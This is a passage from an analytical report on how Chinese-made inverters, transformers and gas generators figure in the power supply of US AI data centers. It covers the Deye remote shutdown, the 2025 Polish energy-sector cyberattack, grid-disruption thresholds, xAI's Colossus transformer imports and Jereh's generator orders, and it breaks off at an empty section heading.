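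Groom wrote in the opening sentence that officials had found "no evidence" of malicious equipment in the inverters of the nation's power infrastructure. The department's wording was more cautious. It did not rule out suspicious signs that fell short of proof, and it covered only wireless functions in the inverters the laboratories had examined. That conclusion would not cover a malicious program that used the inverter's ordinary internet connection, or the batteries, which were the subject of the most specific claim in the original story. The public record therefore neither confirms nor rebuts the claim that batteries contained cellular radios.

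The department still considered supply chains a threat. It said implanted communications in one inverter would be unlikely to affect the whole grid. Coordinated manipulation across several sites would be harder to carry out but could do more damage. The US standards institute NIST similarly says that one wrongly configured small inverter in a home or business hardly matters, but a large number could affect grid stability. The German broadcaster DW reported in 2026 that there was no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

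The point about single inverters is less reassuring for an AI campus. Its battery storage system may contain dozens of identical inverters under one site controller, so an attacker who wanted to disrupt only that campus would not need to coordinate across sites.

### Market shares and coordinated attacks

A coordinated attack would be easier because many sites use equipment from the same few companies. The best-known figures come from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which measures solar inverter shipments by generating capacity and classifies companies by headquarters location. In 2022, the five largest vendors, all Chinese, had 71 percent of the world market, including Huawei's 29 percent. By 2024, Huawei and Sungrow alone had 55 percent, and nine of the ten largest vendors were Chinese. PV Tech's *APAC led 589GW global PV inverters shipments in 2024* reports that Huawei shipped 176 gigawatts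 that year and Sungrow 148.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) measures national shares by factory location instead, and includes inverters for batteries as well as solar panels. China had about 80 percent of the world's manufacturing capacity in 2025 and Europe about 8 percent, according to the IEA's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026). A Western company's factory in China counts toward China's share in the IEA figures but not in Wood Mackenzie's, while a Chinese company's factory abroad counts toward it only in Wood Mackenzie's. Company headquarters, which Wood Mackenzie uses, is the better guide to who writes the firmware, but factory location matters more for the risk of an export ban.

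Global figures are also a poor guide to American exposure. Huawei left the US inverter market in 2019, and Sungrow was the largest supplier there in 2024. For battery equipment, the Idaho researchers counted the power conversion models on California's approved lists as of April 2024 and found that 69.4 percent came from China and 4.2 percent from the United States. These percentages count models rather than units sold. Culler and colleagues cite a Chinese production share of 70 to 90 percent, but for "essential grid components", a much wider category that includes batteries and control systems. None of these figures measures what AI campuses have installed.

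A study by the consultancy DNV for the trade group SolarPower Europe concluded that an attacker who controlled 3 gigawatts of generation could seriously affect Europe's grid. The European Solar Manufacturing Council estimates that Chinese-made inverters connect more than 200 gigawatts of solar power there, so an attacker would need to control less than 1.5 percent of that capacity to reach 3 gigawatts.

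### What a sample of 30 can rule out

The 30 inverters with clean results are a small sample of the market. The Idaho researchers counted more than 1,500 eligible inverter models from 96 manufacturers on California's list alone, and considered it nearly impossible to analyze every model thoroughly.

Suppose that a share *p* of all inverters contains an implant, that inspectors choose *n* inverters at random, and that they recognize every implant they come across. The probability that all *n* are clean is

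(1 − *p*)^*n*

By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* that would make this probability 5 percent. Larger shares would give a clean sample even less often, so the inspectors can reject them with 95 percent confidence. Solving for *p* gives the upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 30, the bound is about 9.5 percent. If that share of inverters had implants, a random sample of 30 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The true share could easily be zero, but the sample alone cannot rule out a share below 9.5 percent with 95 percent confidence.

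| Clean inverters in a random sample | 95 percent upper bound on the share with implants |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 9.5 percent |
| 299 | Just under 1 percent |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1 percent |

The result is strong evidence against the most alarming version of the story, in which implants are a normal feature of Chinese inverters. If a fifth of all inverters had them, a random sample of 30 would come up clean only about once in 800 tries. It is much weaker evidence against a rare implant. To exclude a share of 1.5 percent, roughly the fraction of Chinese-connected solar capacity in the European estimates, inspectors would need about 200 clean inverters. (The comparison is rough, because it treats inverters of different sizes as equal.)

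The same sample of 30 had two documentation discrepancies, a rate of about 7 percent, with a 95 percent range of about 1 to 22 percent. Undocumented communications could therefore be quite common even if no implants exist, so finding them is weak evidence of sabotage.

Even the 9.5 percent figure depends on assumptions that may be wrong. It assumes the laboratories chose the inverters at random, but the news accounts do not explain how they chose them. The clean result is more reassuring than the calculation suggests if they picked models that already looked suspicious, and less reassuring if they took whatever was easy to obtain. Testing several units of the same model would also add little information about a design flaw, since every unit would have it. For such flaws, the number of different models matters more than the number of inverters, and it may have been well below 30.

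Inspectors can also miss implants, especially in firmware, and Sandia faced the same difficulty. If the laboratories could detect only half of all implants, the upper bound doubles to about 19 percent.

Targeting is a more serious problem for an AI campus. An attacker who wanted to reach one company could alter a single shipment, at the factory or on the way. So few inverters would then have implants that even a large national sample would probably miss them. A large campus order may have a known buyer and delivery address, which makes such targeting possible. The campus could learn more by inspecting a few inverters from its own delivery than from hundreds of clean results elsewhere. There is no public evidence that anyone has targeted a data center in this way, but the department's inspection was not designed to detect it.

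Finally, the laboratories could examine only the firmware installed at the time, so an inverter that was clean then may not stay clean. Manufacturers regularly update firmware to fix faults and security flaws, and the IEA points out that an update can also carry malicious software. When the FCC (2026), the federal communications regulator, restricted new foreign-produced models in July 2026, it cited dependence on foreign supply and the inverters' ordinary remote connections, not secret radios.

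## Inverters and power sites disabled through ordinary remote access

In November 2024, inverters from the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and several other countries during a dispute over sales rights. Nothing suggests that a secret radio was involved. In December 2025, hackers with no known link to any equipment maker got into more than 30 energy sites in Poland through connections that technicians and grid operators used for routine work.

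### The Deye shutdown

Deye builds hybrid inverters, which manage both solar panels and batteries, for the American company Sol-Ark, which sells them under its own name. According to BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, Sol-Ark has had the exclusive right to sell them in the United States since 2018. Several other companies sold Deye-branded inverters there anyway, and Sol-Ark went to court. On November 15, 2024, some of these units shut down. Their screens showed a notice that the owner could not use the inverter in the United States, Britain or Pakistan, with a contact for each country.

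Early reports that Sol-Ark's own inverters had stopped were wrong. The notice directed owners to Sol-Ark for help, but Sol-Ark told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that the units were not its brand and that it had no control over what Deye did. It offered the owners discounted replacements until the end of the year.

Deye told heise online that only "a few inverters" had shown the notice, all in the United States, and that it had not controlled them remotely. It said its inverters regularly check whether they are authorized and automatically display the notice if the check fails. It gave safety as the reason, because the units lacked the UL certification that its contracts require for American sales.

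Parts of this account are hard to believe. Deye described only a pop-up, but EG4 Electronics (2024) and its partner Luxpowertek, which compete with Deye, announced on November 19 that homeowners' inverters had stopped working. They also said the messages referred to exclusivity agreements, which have nothing to do with safety. Owners also reported shutdowns in Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama. One commenter on BornCity wrote that his inverter in Costa Rica, a European model, was off for 16 days until Deye gave him a code. Nobody has verified his story, but it would be consistent with a lock that only Deye could open.

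It is unclear from public accounts how the lock worked. BornCity believes that Deye sent the shutdown command over the internet, perhaps using lists of serial numbers, and that units without a connection kept running. Deye's explanation implies a check built into the inverter's software. An owner could block a remote command by disconnecting the inverter from the internet, but that might not defeat a built-in check. In either case, Deye was technically able to disable equipment that customers had already paid for.

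There is no independent count of the disabled units. Reports from several countries suggest more than the "few" Deye described, but they don't provide enough information to estimate a total. There is no sign that the Chinese government was involved, and the commercial dispute is enough to explain the shutdown. An American manufacturer with the same software could have done the same. A large AI campus that buys directly from the maker can prohibit such locks in its contract, but one that buys surplus or resold inverters in a hurry may not know what conditions the software contains.

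### The attack in Poland

The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes coordinated attacks on December 29, 2025, during cold, snowy weather. The targets included at least 30 wind and solar farms, a large heat-and-power plant and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska concluded that the attackers wanted only to destroy, and compared the attacks to arson. In August 2026, its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* added another target, a smaller heat-and-power plant where the attackers had done more to interrupt operations.

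| Energy site | What the attackers damaged or stopped | Effect on supply |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar farms | Hitachi and Mikronika substation controllers, some Hitachi protective relays, Moxa communication devices | Grid operators lost remote contact; generation continued |
| Large heat-and-power plant, nearly 500,000 customers | Data on some computers, before security software blocked the malware | None reported |
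| Smaller heat-and-power plant, about 50,000 residents | Siemens controllers, Moxa devices, a WAGO controller | A steam turbine stopped briefly; customers kept heat and power |

None of the equipment makers that CERT Polska names is Chinese. Hitachi Energy is Japanese-owned, Mikronika is Polish, Moxa is Taiwanese, and Siemens and WAGO are German. The attackers entered the wind and solar farms through firewalls made by Fortinet, an American company. Those firewalls accepted logins from the internet without two-factor authentication, and much of the equipment behind them still had default passwords. Hitachi's relays would have disabled the default account automatically if the owners had followed the company's recommendations.

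The attackers reached the smaller plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that the local grid operator used to communicate with the energy sites it served. CERT Polska had never seen this route used in a real attack. The attackers spent more than a week exploring the plant's systems before they stopped anything. Maintenance was under way on the day of the attack, so the staff at first blamed a contractor's mistake. CERT Polska believes that similar network configurations are common in other countries, and advises owners to trust such a network no more than the internet. That advice also applies to an AI campus that generates its own power and communicates with its utility over a network it doesn't manage.

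Investigators agree that the attackers were Russian but disagree about which group they belonged to. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and hijacked routers largely matched those of a group called Static Tundra, which The Hacker News (2026) links to a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service. The Slovak security company ESET (2026) instead blamed Sandworm, with "medium confidence", because the malware resembled that group's earlier work. Western governments tie Sandworm to Russian military intelligence. CERT Polska considered the resemblance too general to prove anything but could not rule out Sandworm's involvement. The American security company Dragos blamed a group it calls Electrum, which other researchers associate with Sandworm.

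CERT Polska said the attackers had enough access to the wind and solar farms to put generation at risk, but that losing all 30 at once would not have destabilized the Polish grid at the time. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites*, which summarizes Dragos's findings, puts the affected capacity at about 1.2 gigawatts, or roughly 40 megawatts per site on average.

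The attack is strong evidence against treating country of origin as the main risk. A site full of European, American and Taiwanese equipment was vulnerable because its owners had not changed the default passwords, and a ban on Chinese products would not have prevented the attack. But the attackers had to break in from outside and prepare for weeks, which a manufacturer with a standing connection to its products would not have to do.

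### Flaws in inverters and their cloud services

Hackers can also use a manufacturer's standing connection if they break into the cloud service behind it. Bitdefender's *60 Hurts per Second* describes flaws in the management platforms of Deye and Solarman, a Chinese company whose data loggers and cloud service many inverter brands use. The researchers found that they could take over any account, including those that installers use to change inverter settings. Solarman's platform served more than two million solar plants with a combined capacity of about 195 gigawatts. Both companies fixed the flaws after Bitdefender reported them. (Bitdefender's comparison with the power needs of the whole United States is wrong, since average American demand is well over 400 gigawatts and solar panels rarely produce their full capacity.)

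Western manufacturers have had similar problems. The security company Forescout found 46 new flaws in products from two Chinese makers, Sungrow and Growatt, and from SMA of Germany. According to Elektor's *Solar Power Inverters*, Forescout had examined six of the ten largest vendors, and the makers have since addressed all 46 flaws. Remote access remains even after known flaws are fixed. An expert quoted by PV Tech called the cloud infrastructure the main source of risk and said attackers from any country could exploit it. She also said that China does not allow remote control of devices in its own power grid.

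Before the Polish attack, the known incidents involving solar equipment were minor. The consultancy DNV lists several in SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025). In 2023, Romanian solar owners who wanted to sell more electricity used installers' logins to turn off a setting that let utilities reduce the owners' output. In 2024, criminals took over about 800 solar monitoring devices and used them to hide bank thefts. A pro-Russian group published stolen logins for 22 sites in Lithuania but did nothing further with them. Manufacturers played no part in these incidents.

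DNV also scored the threats from hackers and manufacturers on impact, ease and likelihood, each from 1 to 5, and multiplied the three numbers. Hackers who steal a manufacturer's access to its inverters scored 4 × 3 × 3 = 36. A manufacturer that helps a government misuse the same access scored 5 × 5 × 1 = 25. That attack would be trivially easy, but DNV gave it the lowest likelihood because it has no precedent and might count as a declaration of war. DNV rated both risks "high" and treated scores within a level as equivalent.

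Once DNV takes European cybersecurity law into account, the risk from hackers falls to "medium", because better passwords, access controls and software practices make break-ins harder. The risk from a cooperating manufacturer stays "high", because a company acting on its government's orders can ignore or get around those controls. This is the best argument for still considering a maker's nationality after Poland. The argument depends on how likely such an order is, and DNV's likelihood score is only a judgment.

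### How many gigawatts would disturb Europe's grid

The attackers in Poland would have needed about 75 wind and solar farms, at about 40 megawatts each, to control 3 gigawatts, and about 250 to control 10 gigawatts. Many inverter makers can reach that much capacity through one cloud service, so estimates of the danger focus on these companies.

Europe's grid runs at 50 hertz, and the frequency drops when a large amount of generation suddenly disappears. DNV's 3-gigawatt threshold equals the grid's reserve, so a loss of that size would use up the reserve but not necessarily cause a blackout. DNV estimated that it would take a loss of 10 gigawatts to cause a cascading outage, in which one failure sets off others. It said a more precise figure would need further research and would probably vary across the grid.

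Other estimates fall in the same range but come with less explanation. A Forescout text reposted by Energy Jobline cites earlier research estimating that a loss of 4.5 gigawatts would lower the grid frequency to 49 hertz, at which point operators must cut off some customers. Unnamed experts in the 2025 Reuters story, which The Watch reprinted, said control of 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption. Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council gives a figure of about 10 gigawatts in DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026).

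A 2023 incident suggests that the lower figures are too pessimistic for ordinary conditions. Two French nuclear plants disconnected at the same moment and Europe lost 2.66 gigawatts, but the frequency fell only to about 49.88 hertz. If the drop grew in proportion to the loss, reaching 49 hertz would take about 22 gigawatts. The true threshold is probably lower, because the reserve runs out at around 3 gigawatts and the grid is more fragile when demand is low. Still, for the 4.5-gigawatt estimate to be right, a loss less than twice as large would have to cause a frequency drop about eight times as large.

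DNV's simulations for SolarPower Europe found that manipulating inverters on a large scale could also cause sudden voltage swings, which might make protective equipment disconnect other power plants. DNV withheld the scenarios and detailed results for security reasons, so outsiders cannot check how much capacity this would take.

To estimate who could reach that much capacity, DNV used inverter shipments to Europe from 2015 through 2023 and assumed that each maker can control or update 70 percent of its installed inverters. It counted seven makers above 10 gigawatts, but its published shipment figures support only six:

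| Maker | Headquarters | Shipped to Europe, 2015–2023 (GW) | Within remote reach at 70 percent (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | China | 114 | 80 |
| Sungrow | China | 54 | 38 |
| SMA | Germany | 30 | 21 |
| SolarEdge | Israel | 25 | 18 |
| GoodWe | China | 17 | 12 |
| Fronius | Austria | 17 | 12 |

Three of the six companies are not Chinese. A hacker who broke into SMA's or SolarEdge's systems could in theory reach enough capacity to pass DNV's higher threshold, though Huawei alone has about four-fifths as much capacity within reach as the other five combined. Solar panels produce their full capacity only in strong sunshine, and switching them off at night would remove no power from the grid.

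No Chinese maker is known to have shut down inverters on near this scale. Even if Deye had disabled 10,000 household units of 10 kilowatts each, which nobody has alleged, the total would have been only 0.1 gigawatts. The European thresholds don't apply directly to the United States, which has several separate grids. Texas, where developers are building many large AI campuses, has a much smaller grid than continental Europe's, so a sudden loss of the same size would disturb it more.

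## Chinese transformers at xAI's Colossus and in US import records

No AI company is known to have owned any of the disabled inverters or hacked power sites. The best-documented link between a leading AI site and Chinese grid equipment is in customs records for Colossus, the data center in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI trains and runs its Grok models. An xAI affiliate imported more than 2,000 metric tons of transformers from China in about a year. The records are good evidence that the transformers arrived, but they contain almost no information about the transformers' security.

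### The shipments to Tennessee

Bills of lading, which list a ship's cargo and its recipient, show at least eight shipments of Chinese transformers since October 2024 to CTC Property LLC, the xAI affiliate that manages the Tennessee site. Oligarch Watch, a publication that investigates very rich people, first reported the shipments in late 2025 in *Musk's AI supercomputer, used by U.S. military, secretly relies on Chinese hardware*, using US Customs records compiled by the trade-data service Datamyne. The shipments came from Shanghai, according to The Daily Beast's *Musk's AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate*.

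All the transformers were three-phase units filled with mineral oil, a common type at industrial sites. Some are rated above 10,000 kilovolt-amperes (10 MVA), and others between 650 and 10,000. Those ranges are classes in the US customs tariff, so they don't give the actual sizes. A transformer in the upper class could be a 12-MVA unit or a 250-MVA one that connects a whole campus to the transmission grid. Oligarch Watch does not name a manufacturer.

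The number of transformers is also unclear. The shipments came in 1,069 packages and weighed 2,218 metric tons, averaging about two tons per package. A 10-MVA transformer weighs around 20 tons, and its radiators and other fittings often travel separately, so many of the packages must have held parts. Together, the shipments weighed about as much as ten transformers like the one at Sandia.

The weight of the Chinese units suggests a total capacity of roughly 1,000 MVA, since oil-filled transformers in this range weigh about 2 kilograms per kilovolt-ampere. The Argonne design for a 500-megawatt site has 2,000 MVA in its large power transformers and substation transformers alone. The Chinese units could therefore be an important part of the power supply at Colossus, but they are probably not all of it. According to Oligarch Watch, xAI also bought transformers from Hyosung Hico, a South Korean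 supplier with some American production, and disclosed the purchase.

xAI did not answer Oligarch Watch. It sent The Daily Beast three words, "Legacy Media Lies", which do not dispute any particular fact in the records. Neither article includes a reply from a Chinese manufacturer, and a company that nobody has named has little reason to give one.

### What shipping records cannot show

The records support the claim that xAI's affiliate bought and received the transformers. They do not establish that Colossus "relies" on them, as the headline says, because a bill of lading does not record where the cargo was installed. Construction at the first Colossus began in June 2024, according to a letter to Musk from Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the first shipments came four months later. While these shipments were arriving, xAI was also building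 a second, larger data center in Memphis, Colossus 2. The timing is consistent with an expansion of the first site or construction of the second, and some units may have been stored as spares.

The records also do not list the transformers' controls. Transformers below 10 MVA are mostly distribution transformers, which often have nothing a hacker could reach. The larger units may have tap changers and monitors, but American or European companies could have made those, as they reportedly did most of the electronics on the Sandia transformer. Whether anyone outside xAI can reach them depends on how xAI connected them, which its network plans would show.

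Even a transformer with no electronics carries some risks that don't depend on bad intent. Transformers from one factory may share a manufacturing defect that causes several of them to fail. xAI would also need replacements that fit, perhaps from the same Chinese supplier.

Bills of lading don't reliably show who owns the factory, and they omit many imports. The public US records cover only goods that arrive by sea, and list them under the importer's name. Searching them for an AI company would not find a Chinese transformer that its electrical contractor imported, or one that came by truck from a warehouse in Mexico. The figures for Colossus are therefore a minimum. xAI's purchases may also have been easier to find than its competitors' because its affiliate imported the equipment directly, so the absence of similar reports about other companies is weak evidence that they don't buy Chinese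 equipment.

### The Pentagon contract and the claims about backdoors

Colossus attracted attention mainly because of xAI's government work. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes of advanced AI for national security. In September the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, approved Grok for other agencies. The Pentagon contract concerns xAI's models, and its announcement did not make clear which data center would run them for the military.

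In June 2026, the Justice Department told a court that the Grok model running at Colossus 2 "supports mission-critical operations", as Morales (2026) reported in *U.S. gov't asks court to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI*. The department was trying to end a lawsuit over the site's gas turbines, so it had a reason to stress the site's importance. But if the statement is even roughly accurate, a long outage there would affect more than xAI's customers.

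The evidence that the transformers are dangerous is much weaker than the evidence that they arrived. Oligarch Watch quotes an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a security consultancy, that "back-door electronics are known to have been installed in Chinese-made transformers." It also quotes Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, which wrote in July 2025 that "backdoors" had been "periodically identified" in Chinese energy components. Neither quotation identifies a specific device or discovery. Little is public about the Sandia transformer, so Gladstone's "known" is too strong.

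Gladstone's researchers also told Time magazine about an attack on an AI data center that could have shut it down for months if it had succeeded. They did not name the targeted component, and nothing in the account connects the attack with China or transformers.

Oligarch Watch makes a better criticism, that xAI's risk management framework has no rules for supply chain security, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's do. Such rules could allow Chinese transformers but require xAI to choose the electronics itself and record who can connect to them.

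### Why the import figures seem to conflict

Colossus is part of a growing trade, but the national figures appear to contradict one another. The most widely quoted is Wood Mackenzie's count of "high-power" transformers from China, which Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* takes from Bloomberg. *Power Surge*, by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, gives China's share of imports. A third set of figures comes from *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the Coalition for Prosperous America, which campaigns for tariffs and domestic manufacturing.

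| Source | What it measures | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood Mackenzie, in Tom's Hardware | Number of "high-power" transformers from China | Under 1,500 (2022) | Over 8,000 (January–October 2025) |
| USCC | China's share of imported high-voltage transformers | 3% (2020) | 10% (2024) |
| USCC | China's share of imported low-voltage transformers | 66% (2020) | 54% (2024) |
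| Coalition for a Prosperous America | China's share, by value, of imports under customs heading 8504 | 27% (2020) | 10% (2025) |

A quick reader could conclude from the first row that China is flooding the market for the largest transformers, and from the last row that it is leaving the American market.

Most of the 8,000 units cannot be large power transformers. The coalition puts all imports from China under heading 8504 at $3.6 billion in 2025. Even if all of that had gone to the 8,000 transformers, their average price would have been only $450,000. WAPA paid nearly $3 million for the transformer that went to Sandia, and prices have risen steeply since. Official trade data cited by Mabee list only 66 large power transformers from China in 2020, including the 54 above 100 MVA. Imports have grown since, but a jump from dozens to thousands is not believable. Most of the 8,000 are probably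 medium-sized units of up to about 10 MVA.

A count of units will mostly measure smaller transformers, because buyers need many more of them. The Argonne design has 200 distribution transformers and only 4 of the largest kind. A Chinese company that supplied all 200 and none of the 4 would have supplied about 90 percent of the site's transformers by number, but none at the point where all of the site's power comes in.

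The coalition's figures are for heading 8504, which covers chargers, power supplies and other converters as well as transformers. China's 27 percent of the 2020 total comes to about $4.3 billion, so the value of Chinese imports under the heading fell slightly by 2025, while the count of "high-power" transformers rose more than fivefold. Both can be true only if imports of something else under the heading shrank, most likely chargers and power supplies, since electronics companies have moved much of that production out of China. The Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026) uses only the codes for transformers and finds that Mexico supplied 34 percent of imports by value in the year to July 2026. Mexico's share is about 18 percent under the coalition's broader definition.

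Customs figures also classify imports by the factory's location rather than its owner, so a transformer from a Chinese company's plant in Thailand does not count toward China's share. China's exports to Vietnam under the heading rose by about $1.5 billion between 2020 and 2025, and American imports from Vietnam rose by almost the same amount. The coalition calls this a sign of possible transshipment of Chinese goods through Vietnam, and it may be right about some of them. But Vietnam's large electronics industry would import Chinese components and export chargers anyway, so the similar increases are not evidence of relabeled transformers.

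### Where the Chinese share is high and where it is low

The USCC's percentages are shares of imports, which matter more where the United States makes little itself. Domestic factories met only 20 percent of American demand for large power transformers in 2025 and about half of the demand for distribution transformers, according to RMI's *Solving the Gridlock*, from an energy research group. Combining the two sets of figures gives a rough estimate of China's share of the whole American market:

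large: 80% imported × 10% of imports from China = 8%

small: 50% imported × 54% of imports from China = 27%

Both results are approximate because they combine 2024 trade shares with 2025 demand and treat "high-voltage" as "large" and "low-voltage" as "distribution", which are not quite the same categories. But the difference between the results is big enough that even sizable errors would not change the conclusion that China is a major supplier of small transformers to the United States and a minor supplier of the largest ones. St. John reported in *Trump emergency order casts uncertainty over grid battery growth* that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, likewise found that imported transformers come mostly from Brazil, Canada, Germany, Mexico and South Korea.

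The 8 percent figure is probably out of date, though. Ben Boucher, a supply chain analyst at Wood Mackenzie, said in Latitude Media's *Three questions left open by Trump's bulk power executive order* that the United States had not historically depended much on China for large power transformers, but that imports from China had quadrupled since 2023 and the increase was correlated with data center demand.

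The national average also understates the share at AI campuses. Boucher said utilities had largely avoided Chinese suppliers since the first federal restrictions in 2020, while some data centers turned to those suppliers, according to SolarQuarter's *US Bulk Power Equipment Import Restrictions Could Deepen Transformer Supply Shortages* (2026). Nobody has published the actual share, but if data centers bought a quarter of all large transformers, including every Chinese one, about a third of theirs would be Chinese even on the 2024 figures.

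The coalition reports that some American utility executives visited a Chinese transformer factory in January 2026 and found that roughly half the units on the floor were for the United States. The visit complicates Boucher's account because it suggests that at least some utilities are still interested in Chinese transformers. The coalition also attributes the 8,000 imports to utilities, but Boucher is the better source on who the buyers are because his firm produced the count.

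### How long buyers wait

Before 2020, a high-power transformer typically took 24 to 30 months to arrive, according to estimates by the research firm Sightline Climate that Tom's Hardware cites. The wait can now be as long as five years. The Sandia transformer fits the earlier range, since WAPA ordered it in September 2017 and it left Shanghai 23 months later.

Five years is the extreme, however, and recent averages are much lower:

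- For 2024, Derentz, Willey and Bazilian (2026), in *What the US executive order on bulk-power systems gets right*, cite an average of about 120 weeks for transformers and up to 210 weeks for large ones. The figures come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation.
- In September 2025, Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) found signs of improvement but still put the wait for power transformers at two to three years.
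- In April 2026, the firm gave a range of 18 to 36 months for power equipment generally, according to E&E News' *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B*.
- In November 2026, the Climate Leadership Council gave an average of 2.5 years for transformers.

An average wait of 2.5 years does not exceed the top of Sightline's pre-2020 range. The categories differ, so this doesn't mean that waits are back to normal. But the common comparison between "24 to 30 months" and "five years" exaggerates the change for large transformers, because it compares a typical wait with the worst one.

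The increase in lead times is clearer for small transformers. *US Ban on Chinese Power Equipment Threatens $22 Billion Import Market* (Kizhakedath, 2026) cites Energy Department figures of three to six months for a distribution transformer in 2019 and one to two years or longer by 2024. Developers could once order these transformers after construction had started, but a two-year wait can delay a building that is otherwise finished. This helps explain why so many of the Chinese imports are smaller units.

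### Why developers buy Chinese transformers

AI companies buy Chinese transformers mainly for speed. They want equipment in less than 18 months, as Transformer Technology notes, and the usual suppliers often can't deliver that quickly. Wood Mackenzie estimates in *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment* that the American market is about 15 percent short of power transformers. "There's not enough domestic capacity to go around," Boucher told Bloomberg (2026). China has about 60 percent of the world's transformer manufacturing capacity, according to Caixin Global's *China's Power Equipment Makers Ride AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), and its companies deliver faster than their competitors.

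They also charge 20 to 30 percent less, though this probably matters less to an AI developer than to a utility. Electrical equipment makes up under 10 percent of the cost of a data center, so a 30 percent discount on all of it would save less than 3 percent of the total. But a missing transformer can leave the rest of the data center idle. Musk has named transformers as one of the main bottlenecks for AI companies, and xAI was trying to catch up with competitors that had started earlier.

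Chinese commentators use the same shortage to argue that American restrictions make no sense. Chi (2026) reported in *US grid equipment ban a 'political show,' contradicts real industrial needs* that Xiang Ligang, the analyst who defended Jiangsu Huapeng in 2020, said after the August 2026 order that American industry was asking for Chinese products while politicians banned them. Xiang also said the Energy Department had already cleared Chinese equipment. He is right about the demand, but the department's January analysis covered about 30 inverters and no transformers.

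Developers have other options. Crusoe, which is building a 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI, ordered equipment early and secured some of it before new trade barriers took effect. It has also refurbished transformers from closed power plants. Bloomberg does not report that any of Crusoe's transformers came from China. Amazon and Microsoft told Bloomberg that they plan their purchases well ahead, which is easier for companies that build steadily than for a newcomer trying to build quickly. American-made transformers cost an estimated 10 to 25 percent more than imports, according to RMI, so choosing one adds little to a project's total cost if the developer can wait for it.

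Most of the companies Bloomberg contacted would not discuss their equipment problems or where they buy equipment. Google, Oracle, Nebius and CoreWeave declined to comment. Colossus is still the only AI campus that good public sources link by name to Chinese transformers, but given Boucher's remarks, it is very unlikely to be the only one that has them.

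## Chinese-built gas generators ordered for US data centers

A campus that can't get grid power soon enough can buy generators. Jereh Oilfield Services Group, a privately owned Chinese company based in Yantai and listed in Shenzhen, announced about $2.6 billion of orders for gas turbine generator sets from data center and AI companies between November 2025 and July 2026. Jereh had long made oil and gas field equipment and had sold only a limited number of gas turbine sets before, in 2021 and 2023, according to Jiang (2026), in *China's Jereh wins $341 million North America data center power order*.

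### Seven orders in eight months

Jereh's American subsidiary, GenSystems Power Solutions, signed the first six contracts. J&F Power Systems, a joint venture of Jereh and the American jet-engine company FTAI Aviation, signed the seventh. Jereh has not named any of the buyers.

| Announced | Value | Buyer, as described | Location, as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Over $100 million | A "global AI giant" | North America |
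| Probably December 2025 | Over $100 million | Another US customer | Not given |
| January 2026 | $106 million | The November buyer, registered in the US | Not given |
| February 2026 | About $182 million | A US customer | Not given |
| March 2026 | $341 million | A US customer | North America or the US, depending on the report |
| April 2026 | $301 million | A US customer | United States |
| July 2026 | $1.465 billion | A cloud provider, American according to FTAI | Withheld |

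Liao (2025) reported the first order in *China's Jereh Jumps by Limit After Landing USD100 Million Gensets Order*. The date of the second is uncertain. Tang's *China's Jereh Secures Fourth Gas Turbine Generator Order From US Data Centers* dates both of the AI giant's orders to 2025 and the other customer's to early January. But Tang's earlier article, *China's Jereh Gains by Limit After Landing Second Generator Order*, reported the giant's second order on January 14, the day Jereh announced it. The later article probably swapped the dates of the giant's second order and the other customer's order.

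Jereh says its first six contracts, including the other customer's order, were worth over $1.1 billion, according to 彭 (2026), in *约99.5亿元！杰瑞股份控股子公司拿下国际知名云厂商发电机组大单*. The other five contracts add up to only about $1.03 billion.

Sources also disagree on the number of customers. Tang (2026), in *China's Jereh Rises After Landing USD341 Million Gas Turbine Generator Order*, wrote that the March order came from the February customer. Jiang counted four customers by then, and NextFin News' *JEREH Signs Contract to Sell Gas Turbine Generators for U.S. Data Centers* (2026) reported five after the April order. Jereh itself reports six contracts with five customers. The AI giant signed two of the six, so the other four customers signed one each, and the February and March buyers must be different companies.

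Jereh also said it had signed $1.72 billion of contracts with the July customer in 12 months, including the new order and $255 million of earlier business. The March and April orders are each too large to be part of that $255 million, and the AI giant is the only customer that had already signed two of the contracts. The cloud provider is therefore probably the AI giant, and the small remainder may be ancillary equipment. Adding the $1.72 billion to the earlier $1.1 billion would count some orders twice. The correct total is about $2.6 billion, the figure in 中财网's *杰瑞股份签百亿发电大单 数据中心一体化空间大开* (2026).

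The July order makes up more than half of that total, but Jereh withheld the generators' destination as confidential, according to Tang in *China's Jereh Gains by Limit on USD1.5 Billion Turbine Generator Order*. On an earnings call, FTAI Aviation (2026) called the buyer "a leading U.S. hyperscaler", meaning a company that runs very large cloud data centers, but such companies also build abroad. The November order was for a data center in North America, which could be in Canada.

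The July order's size in megawatts is not public either. An analyst on the call mentioned $1 million to $2.5 million per megawatt for FTAI's converted engines, but FTAI would not give exact numbers. If that range is the price of a complete set, $1.465 billion would buy roughly 590 to 1,470 megawatts, enough for at least one large AI campus. Delivery runs through November 2027, and the customer can place more orders under a five-year agreement, according to FTAI Aviation's *FTAI Announces $1.465 Billion Gas Turbine Generator Set Order* (2026).

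### Why American buyers chose a newcomer

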